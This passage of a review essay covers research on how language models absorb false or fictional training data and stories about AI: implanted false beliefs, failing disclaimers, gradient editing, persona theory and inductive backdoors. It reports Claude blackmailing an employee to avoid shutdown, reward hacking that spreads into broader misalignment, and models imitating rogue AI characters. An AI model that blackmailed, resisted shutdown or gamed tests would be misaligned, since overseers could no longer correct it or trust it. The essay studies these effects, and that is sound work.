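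They implanted 24 false claims in this way, one at a time. Some were plausible, such as the claim that the golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to the LIV Golf league in 2022. Others sounded technical but were wrong on inspection, such as the claim that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane. The ones they called egregious contradicted basic knowledge, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

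The beliefs were fairly deep, except for some of the egregious claims. A model finetuned on the false claim that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, rather than 350°F, could use that temperature in indirect tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven. Most of the beliefs survived when the researchers told the model that it had just been finetuned on something false and should reason from first principles. A model that had only been told to pretend a claim was true often dropped it under this kind of scrutiny, so the finetuned models weren't simply pretending.

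Belief in the implanted claims usually appeared at between 2,000 and 10,000 training documents. An obscure novel with a handful of reviews falls far short of that number, but a famous story easily reaches it once plot summaries, essays and fan sites are included. Across several families of models with between 1 and 72 billion parameters, belief was as strong or stronger in the larger models than in the smaller ones.

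### Disclaimers at the top of each document

Slocum and colleagues then repeated the training with a disclaimer at the top of every synthetic document. The short version described the text as a synthetic document "inserted into LLM training data to make them believe something false". A longer version also summarised the false description and identified the untrue parts. A third, more conspicuous version called the text a fake document from "Makebelievistan".

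The disclaimers weakened belief in the egregious claims but had little or no effect on the others. Yet when the researchers asked models directly whether the documents were trustworthy, the models easily found the disclaimer and identified the documents as false. The results were the same when the researchers trained models on invented conversations instead of documents and put the warning in the user's question or the assistant's answer.

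The original Llama model rated most of the documents as obviously machine-made even when they had no disclaimer, yet it still learned from them. Evidently, a model that can judge a text when asked does not necessarily take that judgement into account during training.

With another treatment, Slocum and colleagues did prevent belief. They trained the model on conversations that began with a system prompt, a set of instructions that the user normally doesn't see. The prompt contained the false description, labelled it false, and instructed the model to pretend to the user that it was true. When the researchers removed the prompt for testing, the model didn't believe claims in any category. Putting the instruction to pretend at the top of ordinary documents prevented belief in the egregious claims but only weakened belief in the others, most clearly when the model had to compare the true and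 false descriptions side by side.

Their explanation is that the instruction put the model into a role, so training changed how it plays that role but not its normal, truthful behaviour. If so, role-play may be less dangerous training data than a false news report, provided the model is also in character when it learns from the text. Another possible explanation is that, with the whole false description in the prompt, the model can give the false answers by copying, without storing as much of the claim in its weights. Copying is unlikely to be the full explanation, since the longer disclaimer also summarised the false description and did not prevent belief. But copying may matter more in a conversation than in a document, and the researchers didn't separate its effect from that of role-play.

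### Documents marked as fictional at both ends

Finetuning a model on text labelled false or fictional can still make it treat the text's claims as true. Penman's *Epistemic Goggles* (2026) credits an earlier 2026 paper by Harry Mayne and colleagues with establishing this effect and naming it Negation Neglect. Penman tested a stronger kind of label, with a warning both before and after each document.

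The model was Qwen3-8B, an open model with about a ninth as many parameters as the Llama model. Penman used two collections of roughly 10,000 documents each. One describes the singer Ed Sheeran winning the men's 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics, and includes Reddit threads about whether Sheeran should have spent £4 million on a training facility. The other describes an invented dentist in Portland. Penman mixed each collection with an equal amount of ordinary text. Two smaller tests covered 24 invented novelists and 50 other invented subjects from different fields. Each subject had one paragraph, five paraphrases and a separate short training run.

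The labels were hard to miss. One ran to about 65 words and described the scenario as "wholly imaginary from beginning to end". After training, Penman asked questions about the claims and counted the answers that coherently treated the invented material as false. The percentages were:

| Invented material | Documents without labels | Documents with labels |
|---|---|---|
| Ed Sheeran's Olympic victory | 22 | 22 |
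| Portland dentist | 30 | 0 |
| 24 novelists | 1 | 1 |
| 50 other inventions | 7 | 12 |

The model treated the material as false about 9% of the time on average with labels and about 15% without them. Most of that gap comes from the dentist case, where the unlabelled result has a margin of error of 20 percentage points, so the gap isn't good evidence that labels make the model less likely to treat the material as false. Labelling helped only with the 50 miscellaneous inventions, and only slightly.

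The invented people and things provide the cleaner test, because the label is the only evidence that they are fictional. A model may have learned in earlier training who won an Olympic race, and can reject a false winner on that basis, but that training included nothing about a novelist whom Penman made up. Penman notes that models easily follow such labels when the documents are in the prompt.

The 9% figure has two limitations. First, Penman graded the two smaller tests with the original Qwen3-8B, a weaker judge than the GPT-5.5 model that graded the Sheeran and dentist answers. Second, the documents differed greatly from fiction. They were forum threads, articles and other text written as if sincere, with a retraction attached at each end, whereas a novel has no retraction but contains dialogue, characters' thoughts and many other cues throughout. The experiment shows that an explicit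 label can fail almost completely, but not that a model would treat 91% of the claims in novels as true.

The labels also concerned the texts' truth more than their force, that is, whether the writers were asserting them. A statement that none of the events happened could also introduce debunked rumours. The labels did not indicate that the writers were inviting readers to imagine something, and the model had no examples of how people talk about such writing afterwards.

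### Editing the gradient

Penman proposes leaving the documents unlabelled and changing how the model learns from them. A separate module called Goggles edits the gradient, which is the set of numbers the training program uses to adjust the weights.

The method applies to a common, cheap form of finetuning that leaves the original weights alone and trains a small add-on known as a LoRA adapter. For an input x, a layer with an adapter computes

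h = W₀x + BAx

where W₀ contains the original weights and A and B are two much smaller matrices that training adjusts. At each token, Goggles takes in the layer's input, the adapter's current output and the gradient arriving from later layers. From these it computes a correction r, and the program updates the adapter using g + r in place of the ordinary gradient g. Once training is over, the developer can discard Goggles and run the model like any other.

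Goggles has to learn which corrections to make. Penman first had Qwen answer questions about invented claims, with a prompt that labelled the claims as fictional. In one of these target answers, Qwen gave the supposed strength of Crysolene-7, an invented material, as 48 gigapascals, but added that neither the material nor its discoverer was real. This is close to how a learner that understood force would answer, because it gives the content of the text without asserting it.

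A fresh adapter then trained on documents about the same claims, with no label and no prompt, while Goggles edited its gradients. The program compared the resulting answers with the target answers and adjusted Goggles to reduce the difference, using the loss

L = KL(claims) + λ KL(other questions)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another. The second term compares answers to unrelated questions with the original model's, so that Goggles doesn't learn to call everything fictional. Penman gave the two terms equal weight by setting λ to 1. The training data covered about 4,000 invented subjects, plus four large collections from the earlier work on Negation Neglect.

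Penman then froze Goggles and used it on the unlabelled documents from the four tests, none of which it had been trained on. The model now treated the material as false 94% of the time for Sheeran, 76% for the dentist, 89% for the novelists and 94% for the other inventions, an average of 88%. Penman's headline figure of roughly 91% matches the results only if it also includes a second version of Goggles, which averaged 95%.

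Penman trained that second version to present the documents as part of a test by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The model mentioned this test in 79% of the answers that rejected the claim about the dentist, but in only 10% of those that rejected the claim about Sheeran. It never mentioned the test when answering neutral questions, so it had apparently learned something about where the claims came from rather than just attaching a disclaimer to every answer.

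Goggles did not measurably harm general performance. The model scored 70% on TruthfulQA, the same as before finetuning, and 46% on a set of difficult science questions, up from 43%. The model trained on labelled documents scored 63% on TruthfulQA, which is weak evidence that this kind of training may also reduce a model's general ability to distinguish what is real from what is not.

In-context distillation, a simpler method, did at least as well on the two large collections. It trains the model on the documents and, in the same run, on answers from a copy that has been told the claims are fictional. It scored 95% for Sheeran and 100% for the dentist. But every new subject needs its own questions and answers. Penman estimates that the 74 subjects in the smaller tests would have needed about 1,000 questions, and didn't run the comparison there.

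Goggles avoids this work but takes a lot of computation to set up. Training one took about 12 hours on 16 high-end graphics processors, and a developer needs a new one for each model, each adapter design and each message such as "this is fictional". Penman tested it only on adapters for an 8-billion-parameter model, so whether it would work in pretraining is unknown. Penman also warns that it can fail if the developer updates the weights in smaller steps than those used to train it, although the much longer Sheeran and dentist runs succeeded with steps a tenth as large. The stated margins of error come from reshuffling the documents with a single trained Goggles, so they don't show how much the results would vary if someone trained it again. Some scores are a few points lower in the appendix than in the main results.

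The main obstacle for a developer with a real training collection is deciding which documents to send through Goggles. Penman already knew which documents were invented, and trained on the rest in the usual way. A classifier could pick out most novels but would miss much deadpan satire.

Text that mixes invention with fact poses a further problem. Penman asked about real facts surrounding the invented subjects, and the model's answers had changed hardly more than after ordinary finetuning. But the model already knew those facts, so the test doesn't show what would happen to real details that a model learns only from a historical novel.

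### Why the labels fail

Models' answers about documents in the prompt show that they can understand the labels. Weak wording probably doesn't explain why the labels fail. Slocum and colleagues tried a brief warning, a ridiculous one and a detailed list of falsehoods, and none of them helped outside the egregious claims.

Penman tentatively suggests that a label makes up too few of a document's tokens to have much effect. A 20-token warning above a 500-token article contributes only about 4% of the loss. Penman didn't test this idea, and the longer disclaimers in the Llama experiments are weak evidence against it, because they took up more of the text without working noticeably better. But their content changed along with their length, so a proper test would vary only the length.

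A better-supported explanation is that the labelled documents are ambiguous in the same way as text about a flood that appears only in one novel and its reviews. A model that takes Sheeran's victory to be real can predict the documents, warnings included, about as well as one that takes it to be invented, so which view a model learns depends on its inductive bias. Penman reports that, according to the earlier work on Negation Neglect, this bias favours treating the claims as true. That work also found that a solution consistent with the labels exists but is unstable, so further finetuning moves the model away from it.

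Penman's own results support part of this account. In-context distillation and Goggles both produced adapters that made the model treat the claims as fictional, and these adapters were the same size as those from ordinary training. An adapter of that size can therefore hold the right solution, but ordinary training on labelled text doesn't reach it. Penman also tracked the answers every five steps and found that the model moved towards belief as it trained on more documents, and that the labels did little to slow this. These results don't explain why the bias is towards belief. The reason may be that pretraining data contains far more detailed, consistent accounts that are true than ones that are retracted at length, but neither paper tests this.

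The methods that worked all gave the model, or the module that edited its gradients, examples of how to answer questions about the claims. The experiments with random tags also included such questions in their first stage. The labelled documents came without such examples, and nothing in them required the model to use the label when answering a question later, outside the document. If this difference is what matters, a developer could mix labelled stories with ordinary questions and answers that treat their events as invented, then test whether the model also treats events as invented when a story has a label but no questions. Penman's version of in-context distillation supplied questions for every subject, so it didn't test this.

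Prior knowledge also partly explains the results. Slocum and colleagues found that the probability the original model gave to a false claim predicted fairly well how strongly finetuning implanted it, accounting for about 60% of the variation on most of their measures. Disclaimers helped only with claims that the model already had strong reasons to doubt. Perhaps a warning has little effect unless the model's other knowledge also counts against the claim. Sheeran's victory doesn't fit this neatly, because it is absurd to anyone who follows athletics, yet the labels made no difference. It may be less implausible than a false law of gravity, or the smaller model may have had weaker prior knowledge. The two studies also used different labels and measures, so their results can't be compared directly.

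Slocum and colleagues also looked for signs that the model stores implanted claims differently from real knowledge. They used synthetic documents to teach a smaller Llama model 20 false claims and 20 true ones, and trained probes on its internal activations to separate true statements from false. The probes identified most of the implanted falsehoods, but not the most plausible ones. One probe relied partly on a feature that also responds to hypothetical scenarios, which suggests that the model may represent some implanted claims a little like suppositions. But the synthetic documents contained unusually many words expressing surprise, and the researchers think the probe may have relied on those. Models still used the implanted claims in their answers.

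### Whether style changes what a model learns

If labels fail, a text's style might still affect how much of it a model believes. Fiction usually differs from reporting throughout the text, and a model might learn less from writing that looks invented. The *FictionalQA* dataset (Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues, 2025) allows a partial test. Its creators used GPT-4o to invent 100 events and write about each in five styles: news article, social media feed, encyclopedia entry, corporate document and blog post. They also produced questions about the events and kept only those that GPT-4o could not answer without seeing the documents.

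They then finetuned several Llama and Gemma models on batches in which about 5% of the documents were invented and the rest were ordinary web text. Models trained without the news articles or without the blog posts did about as well on multiple-choice questions as models trained on every style. Training on bare outlines of each event's people, places and facts gave the smallest gain, although the models memorised them almost perfectly. Variety of wording seems to help a model use a claim elsewhere, which fits Slocum and colleagues' finding that more varied documents produced beliefs with wider effects.

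It is less clear that the models learned the events at all. In another run, Kirchenbauer and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on two-thirds of the events and tested it on all of them. Its accuracy rose from 32% to 45% on questions about the events it had trained on, and from 31% to 43% on questions about the events it had never seen. Nearly all of the improvement must therefore come from something other than knowing what happened, such as familiarity with the kinds of names and phrases that GPT-4o tends to invent. The test also had flaws. "Western and Eastern" appeared as a possible answer to almost a third of the questions, usually without making sense, and some other wrong answers were nearly identical to the right one.

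The five styles are all styles of non-fiction, so the experiment can't show whether a model learns less from a novel. Kirchenbauer and colleagues say they did not explore the effect of style in depth. Slocum and colleagues varied other features of their documents. Replacing invented experts and institutions with famous ones, or removing them altogether, made no difference. Rewriting technical language in everyday words weakened belief on some measures, though it also made the documents more generic. Whether the documents were realistic mattered much less than whether they were consistent with the false description and stated the claim directly.

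That last result could mean that novels are either safer or riskier than news. A novelist rarely states an invented event as directly as an encyclopedia does, and may only imply it through dialogue. But a well-made novel is internally consistent, and a fan encyclopedia restates its events in plain declarative sentences. An informative experiment, which neither study ran, would train one model on novels containing an invented flood and another on news reports of the same flood, with the same number of mentions, and then ask both models whether it happened.

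### Human readers

People also pick up false information from stories they know are fictional. *The Representation of Fictional Information* (Gerrig and Prentice, 1991) reports two experiments that used short stories to introduce invented facts. In the first, the facts influenced readers' judgements about what was true. In the second, there were signs that readers still kept the information partly separate from their knowledge of the real world. Gerrig and Prentice concluded that readers form a "hybrid" representation, only partly merged with that knowledge.

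In *Learning Facts From Fiction*, Marsh, Meade and Roediger (2003) ran three experiments in which people read short stories containing information about the real world, some of it wrong. A character might mention that St Petersburg is the capital of Russia. After a short delay, the readers took a general knowledge test. They used what they had read, right or wrong, in their answers, and did so more often if they had read the stories repeatedly. A week later, the effect was strongest for facts that had also come up in the first test.

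The readers knew that they were using the stories to answer. But reading an error also made them more likely to believe that they had known it before the experiment, even when people who hadn't read the story rarely gave that answer. They remembered the claim but had partly lost track of its source. Similarly, the activations of the models trained on random tags usually didn't reveal which tag had introduced an alias.

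Warnings worked poorly on people too. In the first of three experiments in *Learning errors from fiction* (Marsh and Fazio, 2006), telling students that the stories contained errors did not reduce their reliance on the stories. In the second, everyone received a warning, and some read versions written for 12-year-olds rather than 18-year-olds, which should have left them more attention for spotting mistakes but didn't reduce their reliance either. In the third, readers pressed a key whenever they noticed an error, and they then repeated fewer errors on the test, though they still repeated 5% of the errors they had noticed, according to Dreyer's (2013) summary of the study.

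Remembering where they heard a false claim doesn't reliably stop people from repeating it as fact. Fazio and Marsh (2008), in *Older, not younger, children learn more false facts from stories*, read stories containing factual errors to children in the early years of school. Only the older children later repeated the errors as facts, although they were better than the younger ones at remembering where they had heard them. *Memory of fictional information* (2023) argues that keeping track of sources can't by itself explain how people separate fact from fiction in memory.

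The similarity to language models is limited. The general warning in these studies is like a disclaimer above a document, in that the reader could understand it without making much use of it. Checking for errors sentence by sentence helped people, perhaps because it made them compare each claim with what they already knew, but next-token training does not require a model to make that comparison.

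The human and model experiments tested different kinds of false claims. The psychologists tested incidental details about the real world, which fiction often gets right, so learning them from a story is usually sensible. They didn't ask whether readers thought the plot had happened. In Penman's tests, the model came to accept the main event of the documents, such as a pop singer's Olympic gold medal, despite warnings that specifically denied it. The human subjects also read only a few short stories, while the models trained on thousands of documents about a single claim.

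People and models also differ in how well prior knowledge protects them from false claims. In *Creating illusions of knowledge* (2013), people who had correctly answered a question before reading a story, even with the highest confidence, were just as likely to repeat the story's error as people who hadn't known the answer. Llama resisted claims that contradicted basic knowledge, especially when they came with a disclaimer. But the comparison is uneven, because absent-mindedly giving the wrong capital of Russia after reading a story is a much smaller mistake than accepting a new law of gravity.

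## Characters, role-play and stories about AI in training data

A model learns from stories how characters behave as well as what happens to them. A model trained on stories about HAL 9000, the ship's computer that kills astronauts in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, might treat the voyage as a real event. It might also imitate HAL, for example by locking out an engineer who tries to shut it down, or describe itself as a machine like HAL. Any of these can happen without the others. An actor can play HAL without believing the story, and a model could deny any resemblance to HAL in conversation but behave like HAL when it controls equipment.

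### Whose voice a chatbot speaks in

A model learns from many real and invented speakers, and people disagree about who, if anyone, is speaking when it answers a question. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, argues that nobody is. Widely held theories of meaning require speakers to have intentions, to follow conventions, or to stand in the right causal relations to the things they talk about, and current chatbots seem to meet none of these requirements. One argument about assertion draws on the philosopher Bernard Williams, who held that only someone who could choose to speak insincerely can assert anything sincerely, and a machine makes no such choice.

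On Mallory's account, people who converse with a chatbot imagine that a character is talking to them, and the text on the screen is a prop. They need not be deluded, even if the chatbot's words are literally meaningless. Joseph Weizenbaum concluded that users of ELIZA, his early program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's statements into questions, were deluded. His secretary had watched him build it, but after a few exchanges with the program she asked him to leave the room. Mallory compares her to a theatregoer who cries when a character dies. If she had really taken the program for a person, she would presumably have worried about switching it off at night.

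The pretence is about who is speaking, so the content can still be true. In an example Mallory borrows from Walton, someone explains that the town of Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot, and the listener learns where a real town is by imagining a boot. Similarly, a user who asks a voice assistant for the capital of Burkina Faso can learn that it is Ouagadougou, although nobody has asserted it. Mallory calls this "quasi-testimony". Its reliability, like a calculator's, depends on how the system works and what data it uses.

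Mallory grants that the account has exceptions, such as people who mistake a social media bot for a person and argue with it. The account also covers only the chatbots that existed in 2023, and it treats simple scripted programs and large language models alike. It fits least well when people read a chatbot's text without knowing where it came from, since they can't be playing along.

Shanahan and colleagues (2023) described dialogue with a chatbot as role-play. On this kind of view, the model plays a helpful assistant as a forum member might play a ferryman. Applied to this view, Searle's analysis of Conan Doyle writing as Watson suggests that the assistant makes assertions within the dialogue, while the model only pretends to be someone making them. But if Mallory is right that chatbots have no intentions, they can't pretend in Searle's sense, and "role-play" describes what their output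 looks like rather than something they do.

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) names Shanahan and colleagues among its forerunners and describes where the role comes from. In pretraining, a model learns to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional heroes and villains, and AI systems. Post-training then selects and refines one of them, which the paper calls the Assistant. Each training example is evidence about what this character is like. Bayes' rule applies as it did to the unsigned passage, except that the hypotheses are now characters rather than kinds of source.

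Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model assigns 98% probability to a conscientious Assistant and 2% to a malicious one. The conscientious one leaves a security hole in 1% of its programs, and the malicious one in 50%. After one training example with a security hole, the probability of the malicious character rises to about 50%. But if the user had asked for a security hole, perhaps for a class on hacking, both characters would have supplied one and the probabilities would have barely changed.

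This matches two findings that Marks and colleagues cite. Finetuning a model to write insecure code can lead it to express a desire to harm people. This effect is called emergent misalignment, where "misaligned" behaviour is behaviour that conflicts with what developers intend, such as deception or resisting shutdown. The effect disappears when the training prompts explicitly request insecure code, a technique called inoculation prompting. Marks and colleagues compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which doesn't teach the child to bully. However, they think it goes too far to treat finetuning as only this kind of updating.

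Models also describe themselves in ways that seem to come from their training text. When asked why humans crave sugar, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 referred to "our ancestors". Another Claude model, running a vending machine business, told a customer that it was wearing a navy blue blazer. When researchers started a reply for Claude Opus 4 with words about hiding a secret goal, the model wrote that the goal was making paperclips. Making paperclips is a stock example in writing about AI takeovers, and Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that post-training encouraged this answer. The reply shows the model describing itself as a familiar character, but it is weak evidence that the model would pursue paperclips if it could.

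On the persona account, the Assistant can have beliefs and make assertions in the way that a character in a novel can. A false answer can therefore have several explanations. If a character says that water boils at 50°C, the author may have wanted the character to be wrong, may not have known the right temperature, or may have been using the number for something else, such as a coded message. A chatbot's error could likewise reflect the character it is playing or the model's own ignorance, and users often can't tell which. Users also ask this character about the real world and act on its answers, which readers of novels seldom do. The persona account leaves open who, if anyone, is answerable for what the Assistant says.

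Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a chatbot's behaviour the Assistant character explains. At one extreme, the model is a neutral simulator with no aims of its own. At the other, it is an alien agent that plays the Assistant for its own purposes and could stop doing so. A model might also be continuing a story in which a helpful assistant is gradually corrupted, which one could not predict from the Assistant's character.

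One experiment provides some evidence against the neutral view. Researchers wrote a message in which a user flips a coin to choose between a task that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tends to prefer and one that it tends to avoid. They then had the model continue the user's message instead of replying to it. In one example, the model gave a probability of 88% to the result that led to the preferred task and 1% to the other. Before post-training, the same model usually gave each about 50%. The Assistant's preferences evidently affected text written in the user's voice.

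### Pretraining on accounts of AI behaviour

If post-training starts from characters in the pretraining data, writing about AI could influence how a chatbot behaves. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by pretraining models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each. They trained one on ordinary web text and another on web text filtered to remove most discussion of AI and of hostile non-human characters such as HAL. They trained two more on the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behaved badly (for one model) or well (for the other) in high-stakes situations. The synthetic documents were written as research papers, news articles, textbook chapters, science fiction passages and film plot summaries.

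The researchers then told each model that it was an AI and asked it to choose between two actions. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal to either the developers' goals or its own. The synthetic documents covered the scenarios in 2,671 "article" questions, but not those in another 1,503 questions based on textbooks. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action, as a percentage. The last column gives the results after post-training, without a system prompt.

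| Training text | Article questions | Textbook questions | Article questions after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45 | 40 | 35 |
| Most AI discussion removed | 31 | 22 | 31 |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51 | 40 | 27 |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9 | 6 | 13 |

Good examples had a much larger effect than bad ones, and the effect extended to scenarios the documents hadn't covered. The bad examples made little difference before post-training, and afterwards the model trained with them did better than the one trained on ordinary text. But when Tice and colleagues added the bad examples only in the last 1% of base training, the model chose the misaligned action 74% of the time before post-training and 46% afterwards.

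The baseline is hard to interpret. A model that always picked the first option would score 50%, because the researchers presented each question in both orders. The model trained on ordinary text was more swayed by the order of the options than the other models were, so some of its 45% may not reflect a tendency to misbehave. The researchers also trained only one model of each kind, because pretraining is expensive.

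These questions test whether a model told that it is an AI selects the action of a well-behaved or a badly behaved one, which is a limited form of imitation. They don't test whether the model treats the events in the documents as real. The main comparison also doesn't isolate fiction, because the filter removed news and research about AI along with the stories, and the synthetic documents mixed fiction with other forms.

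Tice and colleagues tested stories in a smaller experiment. One set consisted of out-of-copyright fiction rewritten to include a kind AI, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion. Another contained 28,872 stories about a virtuous character whose name was a special token. Both worked much less well than the main synthetic documents. Much of a story's text describes scenery or advances the plot, and these stories seldom involved the high-stakes choices in the test. The main documents closely resembled the test scenarios, so the comparison doesn't show that fiction itself is ineffective training data. The stories about the special-token character helped somewhat when the prompt identified the model as that character.

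OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes a test of the same synthetic documents on a larger model, similar in size to the company's o4-mini. Researchers trained one copy of the model on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AI, another on the same number about badly behaved AI, and a third on neither. They then used reinforcement learning to train all three to reason about mathematics and code, with no safety training.

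On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the models ranked in the expected order, but the differences were smaller. In more realistic chat tests, the copy trained on good examples and the copy trained on bad ones usually scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the copy trained on neither. In tests where the models acted as agents, they did not differ significantly on average. The researchers suggest that any discussion of AI misbehaviour may make the subject more salient to a model, however the AI in the documents behaves. If so, a model doesn't simply copy the AI characters in its training data.

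### The two Terminators

A model sometimes applies its knowledge of a story to a character that its finetuning data only hints at. Schneier (2026), in *Corrupting LLMs Through Weird Generalizations*, quotes the abstract of *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, a study that finetuned a model on benevolent goals matching those of the good Terminator, the robot that protects a boy in the second *Terminator* film. In the first film, released and set in 1984, a robot of the same type is sent to kill the boy's mother. When the finetuned model was told that the year was 1984, it adopted the bad Terminator's goals, the opposite of those in its training examples.

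The finetuning goals were benevolent, so the link between 1984 and a murderous robot must have come from what the model had already learned about the films. The model could make this link without treating the plot as history. Correctly labelling every *Terminator* review as fiction would therefore not obviously have prevented the result, because the model could still imitate a character labelled as fictional.

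The same study produced similar effects with non-fictional characters. After finetuning on outdated names for bird species, a model behaved as if it were living in the 19th century and called the telegraph a major recent invention. In another experiment, the researchers finetuned a model on 90 facts that matched Hitler's biography, such as a fondness for Wagner. None of the facts was harmful or identified Hitler on its own, but the model took on a Hitler persona and became broadly misaligned. The bird experiment also shows how adopting a character can alter factual answers. Marks and colleagues mention one answer in which the model said the United States had 38 states. The model probably hadn't lost the modern figure, but it was answering as someone from a period when 38 was correct.

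### Anthropic's explanation of blackmail by Claude

In 2025 Anthropic published tests in which AI models faced invented ethical dilemmas at work. In the best-known test, the model reads a company's emails and learns that an employee plans to shut it down and is having an affair. *Teaching Claude why* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the employee in up to 96% of runs. Anthropic now largely blames pretraining. Euronews (2026) quotes the company as saying it believes the behaviour originally came from "internet text that portrays AI as evil" and as interested in preserving itself.

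In *Teaching Claude Why*, a longer technical account, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) explain that Claude 4's safety training consisted almost entirely of ordinary conversations, so it didn't prepare the model for situations in which it could act through software tools. They think that in such situations the model treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and continued it the way its pretraining data suggested an AI would behave. They say it most likely learned these expectations from science fiction.

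Kutasov and colleagues tested whether Claude Sonnet 4 was slipping out of its trained character by changing the AI's name in a scenario about sabotaging cancer research. The model misbehaved fairly often under the name Claude and considerably more often under randomly chosen names. This supports the idea that safety training had attached good conduct to a particular character, but it doesn't show where the model's expectations of other AIs came from. To find that out, researchers would need to compare models pretrained with and without science fiction. The closest comparison is by Tice and colleagues, whose model trained on filtered data behaved better, but the filter had removed far more than fiction.

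Kutasov and colleagues also tried to change those expectations by finetuning models on clearly fictional stories about AI characters that follow Claude's constitution, the document that describes the character Anthropic wants Claude to have. The stories weren't about blackmail, but they reduced misconduct in the tests. In a later version, about 12,000 stories narrated the characters' reasoning and showed them setting boundaries and staying calm in difficult conversations. Adding these to other training documents reduced misconduct by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. Training on a large set of documents about the constitution, combined with stories, lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

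Good stories might help even if the original behaviour came from thrillers about human blackmailers, so their success doesn't prove what caused it. The researchers are unsure which features of the stories matter, and suspect that any stories about kind, ethical AI might be enough. The narrated reasoning, the larger models or the different tests could explain why the results were better than in Tice and colleagues' story experiment.

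Anthropic reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has used blackmail in this test. The result can't be attributed to stories alone, because the company also changed its other safety training and trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios much like those in the test.

Models' knowledge of a character was partly separate from their tendency to describe themselves as that character. After training on the constitution, models gave different answers when researchers asked what Claude thinks and when they asked "what do you think". This difference remained even in Claude Opus 4.5, which Kutasov and colleagues take as a sign that the model had not fully identified with Claude.

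### Whether invented examples could backfire

*Alignment pretraining could backfire*, an online essay from June 2026, argues that training on synthetic documents about exemplary AI could eventually produce distrustful models. These documents appear in large numbers, but nothing else in the training data refers to them, so a capable model might recognise them as fabricated. The experiments with reliable and unreliable tags suggest that models can treat documents differently according to their quality. The model would also have been trained on many stories, such as *The Matrix*, in which a character rebels after discovering that those in control have hidden the real world from them. If the model identified with that character, it might deceive its developers. The essay presents this as speculation and recommends honest training data instead, with Claude's constitution as one example.

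One critic replied that there was no evidence for this, and that a model with good initial tendencies was less likely to resent its earlier training than an untouched model was to resent later correction. Developers could also tell the model that the stories were synthetic and what they were for. The critic doubted that this would make the stories less effective, citing Slocum and colleagues' finding that the reliability of a document's source made little difference to what a model learned. The essayist welcomed disclosure but pointed out that the main synthetic collection contained 11 billion tokens, compared with about 20 million in those experiments. The study had also found that implanted claims were fragile when they contradicted basic knowledge, and a larger model might see more of the exemplary documents as contradicting it.

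Another critic thought the problem would arise only if a model recognised the documents during pretraining or remembered them in detail later. Even then, the critic added, the model would have little reason to single them out, because it would also have seen synthetic text made for many other purposes. The author replied that a model might care more about documents that seem to describe the world than about exercises that improve its skills.

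This last objection applies more to Tice and colleagues' synthetic news articles and research papers than to the openly fictional stories in Anthropic's experiments. A made-up news report about a well-behaved AI is deceptive in the way that Janet Cooke's article was, but a model that later recognised a short story about the same AI as invented would not have discovered anything the developer had hidden. The story can also still set an example if the model is told that it is fictional, because readers can admire a character they know to be invented. None of the studies has tested whether models come to distrust developers who use either kind of document.

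### When a model's opinions and conduct diverge

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, tested whether finetuning a model on documents can prevent bad conduct from spreading to new situations. They studied reward hacking, in which a model earns a reward without doing the task, for example by making a program exit before any test can fail. Learning to reward hack can make a model misaligned in other ways. They finetuned Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour because it helps developers find and fix weaknesses. They then gave the model 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, so it could earn the reward only by cheating.

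Before the coding stage, the documents seemed to have worked. The model spoke favourably of reward hacking, kept this view in debates, and judged its own cheating more leniently than the original model did. But once it learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than models trained without the documents. On a combined score from 0 to 1, where higher is worse, its training runs ended between 0.37 and 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 without the documents. The tests included scenarios in which the model could blackmail someone or frame a colleague. The documents had already caused some misalignment before the coding stage, mostly in the blackmail test, but the difference remained when the researchers excluded that test.

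With inoculation prompting, by contrast, the prompt for each coding problem said that reward hacking was acceptable in this case. The model still cheated, but it scored about as well on the misalignment tests as models that never learned to cheat. Another group had earlier found no measurable benefit from such prompts with other models. The documents changed the model's stated opinion of cheating, but apparently not what cheating implied about the character doing it. The prompt may have made each act of cheating look like following instructions.

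Documents can sometimes change such an implication. Jose and Stastny trained another copy on about 19,000 documents saying that reward hackers prefer to judge actions by their consequences. After this copy learned to cheat, its answers to ethical questions judged actions by their consequences much more often, whereas learning to cheat had no such effect on the original model. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, similarly found that two models given the same finetuning could adopt different values, depending on which description of their intended character they had been trained on beforehand. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can create a new association more easily than they can remove an old one, such as the link between cheating and bad character that the model presumably learned in pretraining.

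The experiment covered only one model and one set of coding problems, and its 200 million tokens of documents are probably few compared with what a company uses to train a model's character. With more text, the old association might weaken too. Until someone shows this, a developer who wants to know whether exemplary stories have improved a model's conduct needs to test that conduct once all later training is finished, because the opinions the model states may not match how it behaves.

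## Tests of how trained models separate fact, fiction and irony

### Asking whether something is real

Language models usually recognise famous fictions as fictional, but finetuning on false documents can weaken this ability. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tested Qwen3-8B by asking whether a named person, place or thing was real or fictional and starting its answer with "It is". They then compared the probabilities the model gave to "real" and "fictional" as the next word:

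p(e) = P(real) / (P(real) + P(fictional))

Here e is the person, place or thing in question. The researchers averaged p(e) over three wordings of the question and three system prompts.

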